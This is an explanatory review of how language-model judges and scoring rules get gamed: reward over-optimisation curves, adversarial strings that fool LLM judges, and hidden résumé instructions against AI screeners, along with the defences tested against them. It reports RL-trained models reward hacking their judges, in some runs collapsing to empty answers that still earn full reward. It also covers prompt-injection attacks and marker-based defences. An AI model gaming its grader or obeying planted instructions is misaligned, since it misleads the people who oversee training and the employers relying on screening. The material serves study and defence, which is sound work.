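Zhao and colleagues discovered the stock phrases because a training run failed. They were training a language model to solve problems, with Qwen2.5 72B as the judge, when the model's answers suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The answers contained little more than the opening of a solution, but the judge kept approving them. Training had exposed a weakness in the judge that no one had been searching for.

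Usually the damage is more gradual. Gao and colleagues measured it by using a large reward model in place of human raters and treating its score, called the gold score, as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers labelled by the large one, then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models. As the optimisation went on, the gold score first rose and then fell.

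To compare different amounts of optimisation, they measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point. Let $\pi_{\text{init}}(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the probability after optimisation. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of their ratio over the optimised model's answers, and the distance $d$ is its square root:

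$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right], \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

For example, if a model used to give two answers equally often and now gives one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 and the distance is 0.61.

Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed a different curve in each case:

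$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. A larger $\beta$ makes the gold score fall sooner.

For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, where $n$ is the number of answers. To illustrate, suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Distance | Gold score |
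|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, which is 2 here. Choosing among 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing among ten, even though the winner's proxy score is higher on average. A developer who could see only the proxy would think quality was still improving.

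Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

Random noise in the proxy would slow the rise in the gold score but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, which is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. This fits their finding that bigger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. The size of the language model mattered much less. Two models, one five times the size of the other, reached their peak gold scores at almost the same distance.

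Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping training early, because it gave no better gold score at any given distance. To use either, a developer needs another way to tell when true quality has peaked. Training a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods.

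### What more preference data buys

Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons helped, but found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of $K$, the best achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Intuitively, a developer with $M$ comparisons can only pick the best of the answers that appear in them, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The divergence $K$ should therefore increase only with the logarithm of $M$. With ten times as many comparisons, the developer can raise $K$ by about 2.3.

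They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. That 500-fold increase in data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality when the labels had no errors. For the smallest reward model, though, a curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact form.

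Both studies take the gold score from another model, so neither includes the gap between what raters choose and what people want. In practice, over-optimisation could start sooner than these curves show.

### Strings that a model might write by itself

A search like Raina and colleagues' can produce odd phrases that no model would write on its own. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) looked for strings that a model in training might plausibly produce. Their program needs no examples of working strings. It uses a language model to find the most likely next tokens at the place where an answer belongs, builds strings of one to seven tokens from them, and checks which strings change a judge's verdict from no to yes.

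Two tests used fixed answers. In the replacement test, the string is the whole answer. In the append-only test, the string is added after a wrong answer, which is closer to what a judge would see in practice. The table gives averages over four sets of questions. An attack counts as successful if at least one string in the pool works.

| Judge | Replacement | Append-only |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 86.3% | 58.1% |
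| Llama 3.2 3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |
| Multi-sub RM | 6.2% | 0% |
| Master-RM 7B | 5.8% | 0% |

Master-RM is a judge that Zhao and colleagues trained to resist their stock phrases.

The replacement figures overstate how well a single string works, because each pool contains hundreds of them. Against Llama 3.3 70B on high-school mathematics, the best single string worked 32.7% of the time, the best 70 together reached 71.0%, and only the full pool of 936 reached 99.9%. An attacker with one attempt would succeed much less often than the table suggests, but a training run makes thousands of attempts.

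The judges also fail for different reasons. When Li, Wu and Liu removed all strings containing special formatting markers, speaker names or words such as "answer" and "yes", the success rate of unfamiliar strings fell from 30.4% to 1.4% against Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% against Qwen3 30B. One ordinary conversational word, given as the entire answer, fooled Qwen3 30B on 50% to 87% of questions. Cleaning the input might therefore protect Omni-Judge, but not a judge that accepts plain text with no content.

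Results for the same judge can differ between studies. Zhao and colleagues' ten answers fooled Omni-Judge 14.3% of the time in their own tests but almost never in tests by Li, Wu and Liu. The two teams may have formatted their prompts differently, so a developer would have to test a judge with the exact prompt it will use.

### Training against a weak judge

In the third test, Li, Wu and Liu used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on mathematics problems, with Qwen3 30B as the judge. They gave the small model none of the strings they had found. Each run produced 8,000 answers, and they counted a run as collapsed if the judge approved at least 200 wrong answers. They then repeated the runs with a version of the judge they had retrained on known failures.

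| Problems | Judge | Collapsed runs | Median number of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | Original | 5 of 10 | 168 |
| High-school mathematics | Retrained | 0 of 10 | 40 |
| School arithmetic | Original | 3 of 10 | 86 |
| School arithmetic | Retrained | 0 of 10 | 17 |

Of the 13,190 wrong answers that the original judge approved, 88% were empty. In one run, the model wrote coherent solutions for the first 150 steps. Its answers then became shorter, and by step 170 it was producing nothing and getting full reward. In the worst run, the judge approved 5,629 wrong answers.

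A stronger language model, about 14 times the size, exploited the judge less because it could earn more rewards with correct answers. In three runs, the judge approved 96, 164 and 191 of its wrong answers.

Omni-Judge did worst in the append-only test, yet training against it did not collapse. It is mainly vulnerable to imitation chat markers, which the small model never happened to write, and it correctly rejected empty answers. Qwen3 30B was less than half as vulnerable in the append-only test, but its weakness was easy to find by chance. A developer therefore can't use a test with fixed strings to determine which judge is safe to train against. A person who knew about the markers could still fool Omni-Judge.

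### Training judges on known failures

Zhao and colleagues built Master-RM by adding 20,000 bad examples to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. Each bad example was the first sentence of a full solution, labelled as wrong. None matched the ten stock answers used for testing. The smaller version of Master-RM approved those ten only 0.1% of the time and still agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did.

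Master-RM also resisted most of the new strings in AdvJudge-Zero, but Multi-sub RM did almost as well. Zhao and colleagues had trained Master-RM from the same starting model as Multi-sub RM and on the same 160,000 answers, plus the bad examples. Most of Master-RM's resistance to unfamiliar strings therefore seems to come from ordinary training as an answer checker.

The choice of examples matters more than their number. Li, Wu and Liu sorted their strings into nine kinds, such as short ordinary text and imitation chat markers, and retrained Omni-Judge on different selections. They then tested it on strings found with other model families.

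| Strings used for retraining | Success rate of unfamiliar strings |
|---|---|
| None | 30.4% |
| All 265, sampled as they came | 32.3% |
| All 265, with equal weight for each kind | 10.0% |
| Ten, covering all nine kinds | 4.0% |
| The ten that had worked most often | 98.2% |

Retraining on the ten most successful strings made the judge far worse, apparently because it learned to reject one kind of string and lost its resistance to the others. Each row comes from a single retraining, so the exact figures could change if it were repeated.

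A fresh search found 3,954 strings that the first had missed. These fooled the evenly retrained Omni-Judge on 12.3% of questions and the retrained Qwen3 30B on 10.3%, up from 0.4% with the earlier set. Li, Wu and Liu also ran their search directly on the retrained judges and found no strings that worked. This is weak evidence that the retrained Omni-Judge is robust, because the same kind of search had found only 35 working strings before retraining, each of which worked on a single question. They didn't try other search methods, so this wasn't a full adaptive attack. The training runs are arguably a better test, because the language model, though small, had 500 steps to adapt to the retrained judge.

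Another fix is to keep collecting human comparisons and replace the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance among $k$ successive reward models would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up.

### Reasons, votes and rules

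Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before the verdict does not always reduce false positives. When Zhao and colleagues combined it with a majority vote over five attempts, the average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5 72B fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but that of Qwen2.5 7B rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. On school arithmetic, the smaller judge's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

When a judge model writes out its reasoning, that reasoning can lead it to approve a solution it should reject. Li, Wu and Liu used one such judge, General-Verifier, as the reward, and all five training runs collapsed. If a solution broke off before the end, the judge supplied the missing answer in its own explanation and then approved the solution. Li, Xu and colleagues also found that reasoning models had no consistent advantage as judges.

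Five votes from one judge tend to repeat the same errors, so a group of different judges should do better. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 and 2024 in which groups of reward models reduced over-optimisation, although according to the earlier study's title they "do not eliminate reward hacking". If two judges each approve a bad answer 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will approve it only 4% of the time. But the same stock phrases fool judges from several companies, so their errors are partly shared. A language model trained against the group would also be rewarded for finding those shared errors.

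Li, Xu and colleagues compared eight defences that leave the judge unchanged. Breaking the text into unusual pieces before the judge reads it blocked the most attacks, but also made the judge much worse at grading honest answers. Using a language model to check for manipulation first was a better compromise, though it requires an extra model call for every answer. Eight of the 15 attacks were fixed in advance, so the results are weak evidence of how well the defences would work against an attacker who knows them. A filter for improbable text had some success against Raina and colleagues' phrases, but it would probably miss the strings in AdvJudge-Zero, because they come from a search that picks likely text.

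A program that uses fixed rules to compare the final answer with the reference can't be fooled by an opening phrase, but it rejects correct answers in forms its rules don't cover. On a public test with several types of answer, the rule-based checker Math-Verify was right 67% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-4o. Rules are more useful as a first step before the judge. A rule rejecting empty answers would have stopped 88% of the wrongly approved answers in the training runs with the original Qwen3 30B, although with further training the model might have learned to exploit another of the judge's weaknesses.

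## What protects a deployed system against people who adapt?

The simplest protection is to keep the rule secret, because people can't aim for a cut-off they don't know. But applicants often work out part of the rule, and their mistakes about the rest can make an institution's decisions worse. Other protections work even when everyone knows the rule. An institution can rely less on features that are easy to change, or it can check what applicants tell it and punish lies.

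### The case for secrecy

The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, scores each tax return to help decide which to audit, and keeps both the formula and the scores secret. The argument for secrecy is that if taxpayers knew audits concentrated on certain groups, everyone outside those groups could cheat with little risk. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, McGill Law Journal) collects similar arguments from police forces, insurers and credit bureaus.

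People can still have an incentive to do well when the measure is secret. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out that people who know an institution's goal, but not how it measures progress, may simply pursue the goal. However, people trust a secret measure less, and insiders can exploit what they know. Manheim also considers choosing the measure only after people have acted, which lets the institution penalise attempts at gaming but leaves room for favouritism.

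Companies often keep a rule secret and periodically retrain it as people's behaviour changes. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, call this the industry approach. This approach doesn't suit decisions whose results take years to appear, or institutions that have to explain their decisions. European data protection law, for example, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them.

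### How people learn a secret rule

Hardt and colleagues warned that rules leak and that outsiders can infer them from decisions. In Germany, volunteers donated their credit records to a project that tried to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that determined who could receive social benefits. According to a study that Björkegren and colleagues cite, the resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

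People also act on much vaguer knowledge. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons for saving money in a digital account. Björkegren and colleagues found more than 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score". So applicants facing a secret rule usually have some idea of what to change, though it is often partly wrong.

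### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied what happens when applicants respond to their own estimate of a secret rule. If $f$ is the real rule and $\hat f$ is what applicants believe it to be, the price of opacity is

$$\text{error when people respond to } \hat f \;-\; \text{error when people respond to } f$$

A positive price means that the institution would make fewer mistakes if it published the rule.

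The earlier lending example shows how much harm secrecy can do. Applicants will add up to 20 points to reach the cut-off, so the lender has raised it from 50 to 70. Suppose the lender keeps the new cut-off secret and applicants believe it is 69. Everyone who starts between 49 and 69 moves up to 69, and the lender rejects them all.

| Real cut-off | Applicants' belief | Lowest original score that passes | Accuracy | Price of opacity |
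|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 50 | 75% | 0 |
| 70 | 69 | 70 | 71% | 4 points |
| 70 | 75 | 55 | 74.75% | 0.25 points |
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 71% | 0 |
| 50 | 49 | 50 | 75% | −4 points |

Applicants who believe the cutoff is 69 when it is 70 misjudge only the 1% of applicants with scores between those numbers. Yet this error changes the decision for 20% of applicants, because everyone who adapts ends up just below the real cutoff. Ghalme and colleagues call this 20% the enlargement set. They proved that the secret rule rejects everyone in the set, all of whom a published rule would have accepted.

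Each of these rejections either spoils a correct decision or repairs a mistake. The repairs can't outnumber the mistakes that the published rule would have made. Secrecy therefore has to reduce accuracy if

$$\text{share of people in the enlargement set} > 2 \times \text{error of the published rule}$$

This test is most useful for an institution whose rule is nearly perfect. In the lending example, the published rule is wrong 25% of the time, so the enlargement set would have to contain more than half of all applicants to pass the test. Secrecy can still do harm when the test isn't passed, as it does here.

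The last row of the table shows the opposite result. A lender that set its cut-off without allowing for gaming benefits from keeping it secret, because the applicants who fall short are the ones it should have rejected. A strict cut-off and a secret one solve the same problem, so a lender that uses both may turn away people it meant to accept.

Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. They used the classifier Hardt and colleagues had designed to allow for gaming. When simulated applicants knew the rule, it was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier on data nobody had gamed (84%). When applicants had to estimate the rule from a few other people's results, its error rate was about 9 percentage points higher than when they knew it. Even with 4,096 results to learn from, the error rate was about 4 points higher.

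Secrecy also favoured applicants who knew more people. Roughly half of the deserving applicants whom the published rule would have accepted were refused loans when they had only a few examples to learn from. Prosper's records include a social network, so the researchers could simulate what individual users would learn from their contacts. One woman would have got a loan if she had left her features unchanged. But Prosper had turned down all but one of her contacts, so she misjudged the rule and made changes that led to her rejection.

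The loan requests were real, but the applicants' responses to the rule were simulated. In the main simulations, applicants acted on their best guess at the rule and left no margin for error. Real applicants who can't see a cut-off might aim well above it, and in the lending example an overestimate reduces the lender's accuracy far less than an underestimate. The test used Prosper's own risk scores to define the correct decisions, so it doesn't show how many loans people would have repaid.

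Secrecy has a similar effect when a lender keeps changing its rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. Secrecy can multiply the guaranteed limit on the lender's mistakes by $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ sets how much weight people give to the past. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the limit can be ten times higher. This is a worst-case limit, so an ordinary lender might make far fewer mistakes.

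### Revealing part of the rule

An institution can also give people true but incomplete information about its rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), applicants start with beliefs about which rule is in use, and the institution narrows the possibilities. The best choice of what to reveal is at least as good for the institution as revealing everything, since that is one of its options, and can sometimes be better.

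Suppose the lender uses a cut-off of 60 but announces that it is either 60 or 90, and applicants think both are equally likely. To them, a score of 60 offers a 50% chance of a loan worth 2, so nobody will spend more than 1 to reach it. Everyone who starts at 50 or above gets a loan. Accuracy is 75%, the same as with a published cut-off of 70, but applicants spend only half as much in total. People who start between 80 and 90 still spend on points they don't need.

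This works only while applicants remain unsure. If the lender uses 60 every time, applicants will eventually notice, and then everyone from 40 upwards will get in. If applicants instead prepare for the worst, as Hikri and Rosenfeld assume, those below 60 wouldn't try to raise their scores, because even 60 might not be enough. Accuracy would be 74% in both cases, so the lender needs to know what its applicants believe as well as what their changes cost.

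### When does disclosure lead to harmful gaming?

Cofone and Strandburg argue that institutions exaggerate the danger of disclosure. In their view, revealing something about a rule can seriously increase harmful gaming only if four conditions hold:

- the rule uses proxies that are only loosely tied to the true goal;
- the disclosure concerns features that people can change;
- changing them, together if necessary, is worth what it costs;
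- the changes improve the decision without making the person more deserving.

They illustrate this with an imaginary system that advises on parole. A parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will commit a violent crime, but the system predicts whether the police will arrest the prisoner again. A prisoner can't change that choice of label, so revealing it creates no opportunity for gaming, and it lets the public object that arrest is a poor proxy for violence. Prisoners can change some of their features, but somebody who leaves a gang or finds a job to get a better score has probably become less likely to reoffend.

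Cofone and Strandburg therefore recommend deciding separately what to reveal about the label, the source of the data, the list of features and the weights. Banks already publish some of the features they use, but not the exact weights. The institution's motives also matter, because it can use the risk of gaming as an excuse to hide a weak or biased rule.

They add that rules with many features are hard to game because a person has to understand how the features combine and change several of them together. This fits the experiment by Ebrahimi and colleagues, in which most people missed the best plan when the weights differed. The difficulty is less reassuring when people have software to help, since the methods that find adversarial examples can coordinate many changes.

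### Relying less on what is easy to change

An institution could drop every feature that people can change, but it would lose a lot of information. It can instead give a feature less weight the easier it is to change. Björkegren and colleagues work out how much less for a rule that adds up weighted features. If a feature has weight $\beta$, and the cost of changing it grows with the square of the change, a person who knows the rule will change it by

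$$\Delta = \frac{\gamma\,\beta}{\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is how hard the feature is to change, and $\gamma$ is how good the person is at gaming. The person's score rises by $\beta\Delta$, or $\gamma\beta^2/\alpha$. Suppose $\gamma/\alpha$ is 2. With a weight of 4, people change the feature by 8 units and gain 32 points. With a weight of 2, they change it by 4 units and gain 8. Halving the weight removes three quarters of the gain from gaming.

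As in the lending example, an institution could correct for gaming without losing accuracy if everyone were equally good at it. When people differ, a high score may reflect skill at gaming rather than what the score is meant to measure. Björkegren and colleagues' method searches for the weights that give the smallest error after everyone has responded to them.

They compared it with ordinary methods in a simulation with three features. The first feature predicted the outcome best but was the easiest to change. The table shows the average squared error.

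| Rule | Weight on the first feature | Error without gaming | Error with gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3.04 | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Retrained once | 0.06 | 3.3 | 626 |
| Retrained three times | 0.17 | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Retrained 100 times | 0.32 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Allows for gaming, costs known | 0.50 | 9.2 | 1.9 |
| Allows for gaming, costs misjudged | 0.66 | 6.9 | 10.8 |

The rule that allows for gaming does much worse than ordinary regression on data that nobody has gamed, so a test on past records would favour regression, even though it is the wrong choice once people adapt. Retraining on the data from all earlier rounds eventually comes close to the rule that allows for gaming, but only after some disastrous early rounds. When retraining used only the latest round's data, it kept switching between high and low weights on the first feature. Björkegren and colleagues chose this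 example to show how standard methods can fail, so the differences would usually be smaller.

Even a rough estimate of how hard the features were to change helped. The estimate used in the last row put the difficulty of changing each feature at twice its true value and left out how changing one feature affected others.

An institution that has no estimate of how people will adapt can learn from their responses. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) describes a spam filter whose operator sees only the altered messages, learns afterwards which were spam, and adjusts the rule each time. The operator never learns what the spammers originally wanted to send or what the changes cost them. Over many rounds, the filter's average loss still approaches that of the best fixed rule, given how spammers would have responded to that rule. The result assumes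 that honest senders don't alter their messages.

### Paying people in Kenya to game a rule

Björkegren and colleagues also measured manipulation costs directly, in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Lending apps in Kenya base loan decisions on how people use their phones, and 27% of adults had such a loan at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they built an app that recorded phone use in the same way and paid people according to what it inferred about them.

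In some weeks, participants received no incentive, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen payment for a randomly chosen behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text message sent. The size of the change showed how hard each behaviour was to manipulate. For each US cent offered per action, people sent about 24.5 more texts a week, but phoned only about 0.5 more people during working hours. Incoming calls and texts were harder to change than outgoing ones, and the variation in call length was harder to change than the average length.

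The participants also differed in how well they could game a rule. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had, for instance, a high income or high intelligence. Some faced an ordinary rule and others a robust rule, which accounted for the effort needed to game it. The researchers also varied how much people knew about the rule. Telling them how it worked reduced the performance of ordinary rules by 23% on average and of robust rules by about 8%.

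Transparency therefore worsened the results here even with a robust rule, whereas in the simulations by Ghalme and colleagues, secrecy worsened them. One likely reason is that the Kenyan rules had no cut-off. Someone who slightly misjudged such a rule would earn slightly less, while a loan applicant who stops one point short of the cut-off gets nothing. The Kenyan participants were also real people, who may change little in response to a secret rule.

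The experiment involved no loans, but its larger weakness is that phone use barely predicted income or intelligence to begin with. Rules based on three behaviours explained 1.8% of the variation in income and 0.4% of the variation in intelligence, though they explained 62% of the variation in overall phone activity. An 8% loss might mean something different for a lender whose rule predicts well. People also had only weeks to learn how to game the rules, although the researchers tried to speed this up by discussing good methods with them at the start.

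The percentages come from the April 2020 version of the paper. The same three researchers revised it as *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), and an appendix dated August 2026 uses a new title, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*.

### Checking claims and punishing lies

An institution that adjusts the weights treats a false statement like any other easy change. Often it can make lying harder instead. An employer can ask the university for an applicant's transcript, and a lender can get an income figure from the tax authority. Cofone and Strandburg point out that faking such a record would usually mean breaking into somebody else's computer system.

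People do lie when nobody checks. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which a census added a question about owning a flat-screen television. Officials might use the answers to decide who was poor, and in a later survey people underreported ownership by 16%.

Checking everything is expensive, but random audits can deter lies if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a false claim gets an applicant a loan that is worth $G$ to them. The lender audits a share $q$ of claims, and anyone caught loses the loan and pays a penalty $P$. On average, lying brings

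$$(1-q)\,G - q\,P$$

This is zero or less, and lying stops being worthwhile, when

$$q \ge \frac{G}{G+P}$$

If the loan is worth $1,000 to the applicant and the penalty is $4,000, the lender has to audit at least 20% of claims. If it audits only 10%, a liar still gains $500 on average. With no penalty beyond losing the loan, the lender would have to audit every claim.

Audits are also sometimes wrong. If an audit detects only 60% of lies, the lender has to audit a third of claims instead of a fifth. If 1% of audits of honest applicants wrongly result in a penalty, then auditing a third of 10,000 honest applicants would penalise about 33 of them by $4,000 each. A larger penalty reduces the number of audits needed but does more harm to each applicant who is wrongly penalised.

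When audits work, they avoid the social burden that a stricter cut-off places on deserving applicants. In the lending example, suppose the extra points all come from false claims and audits deter every one. The lender can then publish a cut-off of 50 and judge 75% of applicants correctly, and nobody has to add points to get a loan they deserve. Choosing some audits at random also addresses the tax authority's worry about disclosure, because people outside the usual target groups could still be audited.

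An audit can't help if the claim is true, as it is for the parents who own an attic full of unread books. The school has to give such a feature less weight or find a better proxy. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a software company that screens applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines. The company could use grades in programming courses instead. Grades are easy to verify, and the surest way for a student to raise them is to learn the subject.

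Adding more measures can also make gaming harder, especially if they reward different behaviour, but each one needs checking. Björkegren and colleagues cite research that found that using more indicators of poverty can make welfare programmes worse at reaching the poor when officials are corrupt, because it becomes harder to verify who qualifies.

### Separating a résumé from the employer's instructions

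Language models that screen applications need a further protection, because an applicant's document can contain instructions to the model. Filters search for these instructions and remove them, much as the résumé detectors do. An employer can also mark off the applicant's text and tell the model to judge it without following any instructions in it. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested both approaches in an open-source tool released in September 2026.

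The tool first keeps only the text a person would see on the page. It then removes invisible characters, replaces letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, and deletes phrases that seem to address the evaluator. Finally, it deletes any copies of its two boundary markers from the résumé, so an applicant can't end the marked section early, and places the remaining text between the markers.

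Barach generated 104 artificial résumés and added instructions to 72 of them, using nine ways of hiding or placing the text. Half the instructions used well-known wording, and the rest were worded to get past the filter. An attack succeeded if the screener followed the instruction, raised the score by more than 10 points out of 100, or moved the applicant into the best category.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
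|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Deleting suspicious phrases | 61.1% |
| Keeping only visible text | 33.3% |
| All filters | 16.7% |
| Markers only | 0% |
| Filters and markers | 0% |

The zeros are weak evidence that the markers work. The screener in this test was a simple program, not a language model, and Barach wrote it to follow instructions outside the markers and ignore those inside, so the markers could not fail. Barach acknowledges this and expects some attacks to succeed against real models. In tests by Roy and colleagues, one real model kept following hidden instructions despite a similar defence.

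Researchers have also trained models to take instructions only from a reserved part of the prompt. This should separate instructions from other text more reliably than asking the model to do so in the prompt, but an employer who rents a model from another company usually can't retrain it.

The filters left one attack in six working, and all of those used unfamiliar wording. As a detector, the tool flagged 68 of the 72 altered résumés, and the four it missed had reworded instructions in plain view. The detector can find hidden text whatever it says, while a recruiter may read text that is left visible. The tool flagged none of the 32 unaltered résumés, but with a sample that small, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. Barach recommends that flagged résumés go to a person for review instead of being rejected automatically.

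Markers don't help with invented qualifications, because a model that judges a false job history as part of the résumé is doing what the employer asked. The filters remove qualifications that an applicant has hidden, which matters because most of the hidden text in the hireEZ résumés was of this kind. But a false claim in visible text passes every stage. The employer can discover it only by checking with the university or previous employer, as it could before it used AI. The first version of the tool also can't read PDF or Word files, the usual formats for a résumé.

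### What European law will require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use. They must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that the law names, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err.

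High-risk uses include hiring, university admissions, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The duties were due to apply to these uses from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

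Article 15 doesn't set a minimum robust accuracy or say which attacks a developer must test, so its effect depends largely on technical standards and on what regulators consider appropriate. If the standard is weak, a system could pass the required test and still fail against an adaptive attack. It is also unclear how far the article covers ordinary applicants. A hidden instruction in a résumé is an input designed to make a model err, but the employer invited the applicant to submit the document, so the applicant may not count as an unauthorised third party. The wording about attacks is a poor fit for someone who opens a second credit card to improve a credit score, since that person hasn't lied or broken into anything. The lender's general duty to use an accurate system may still apply in that case.
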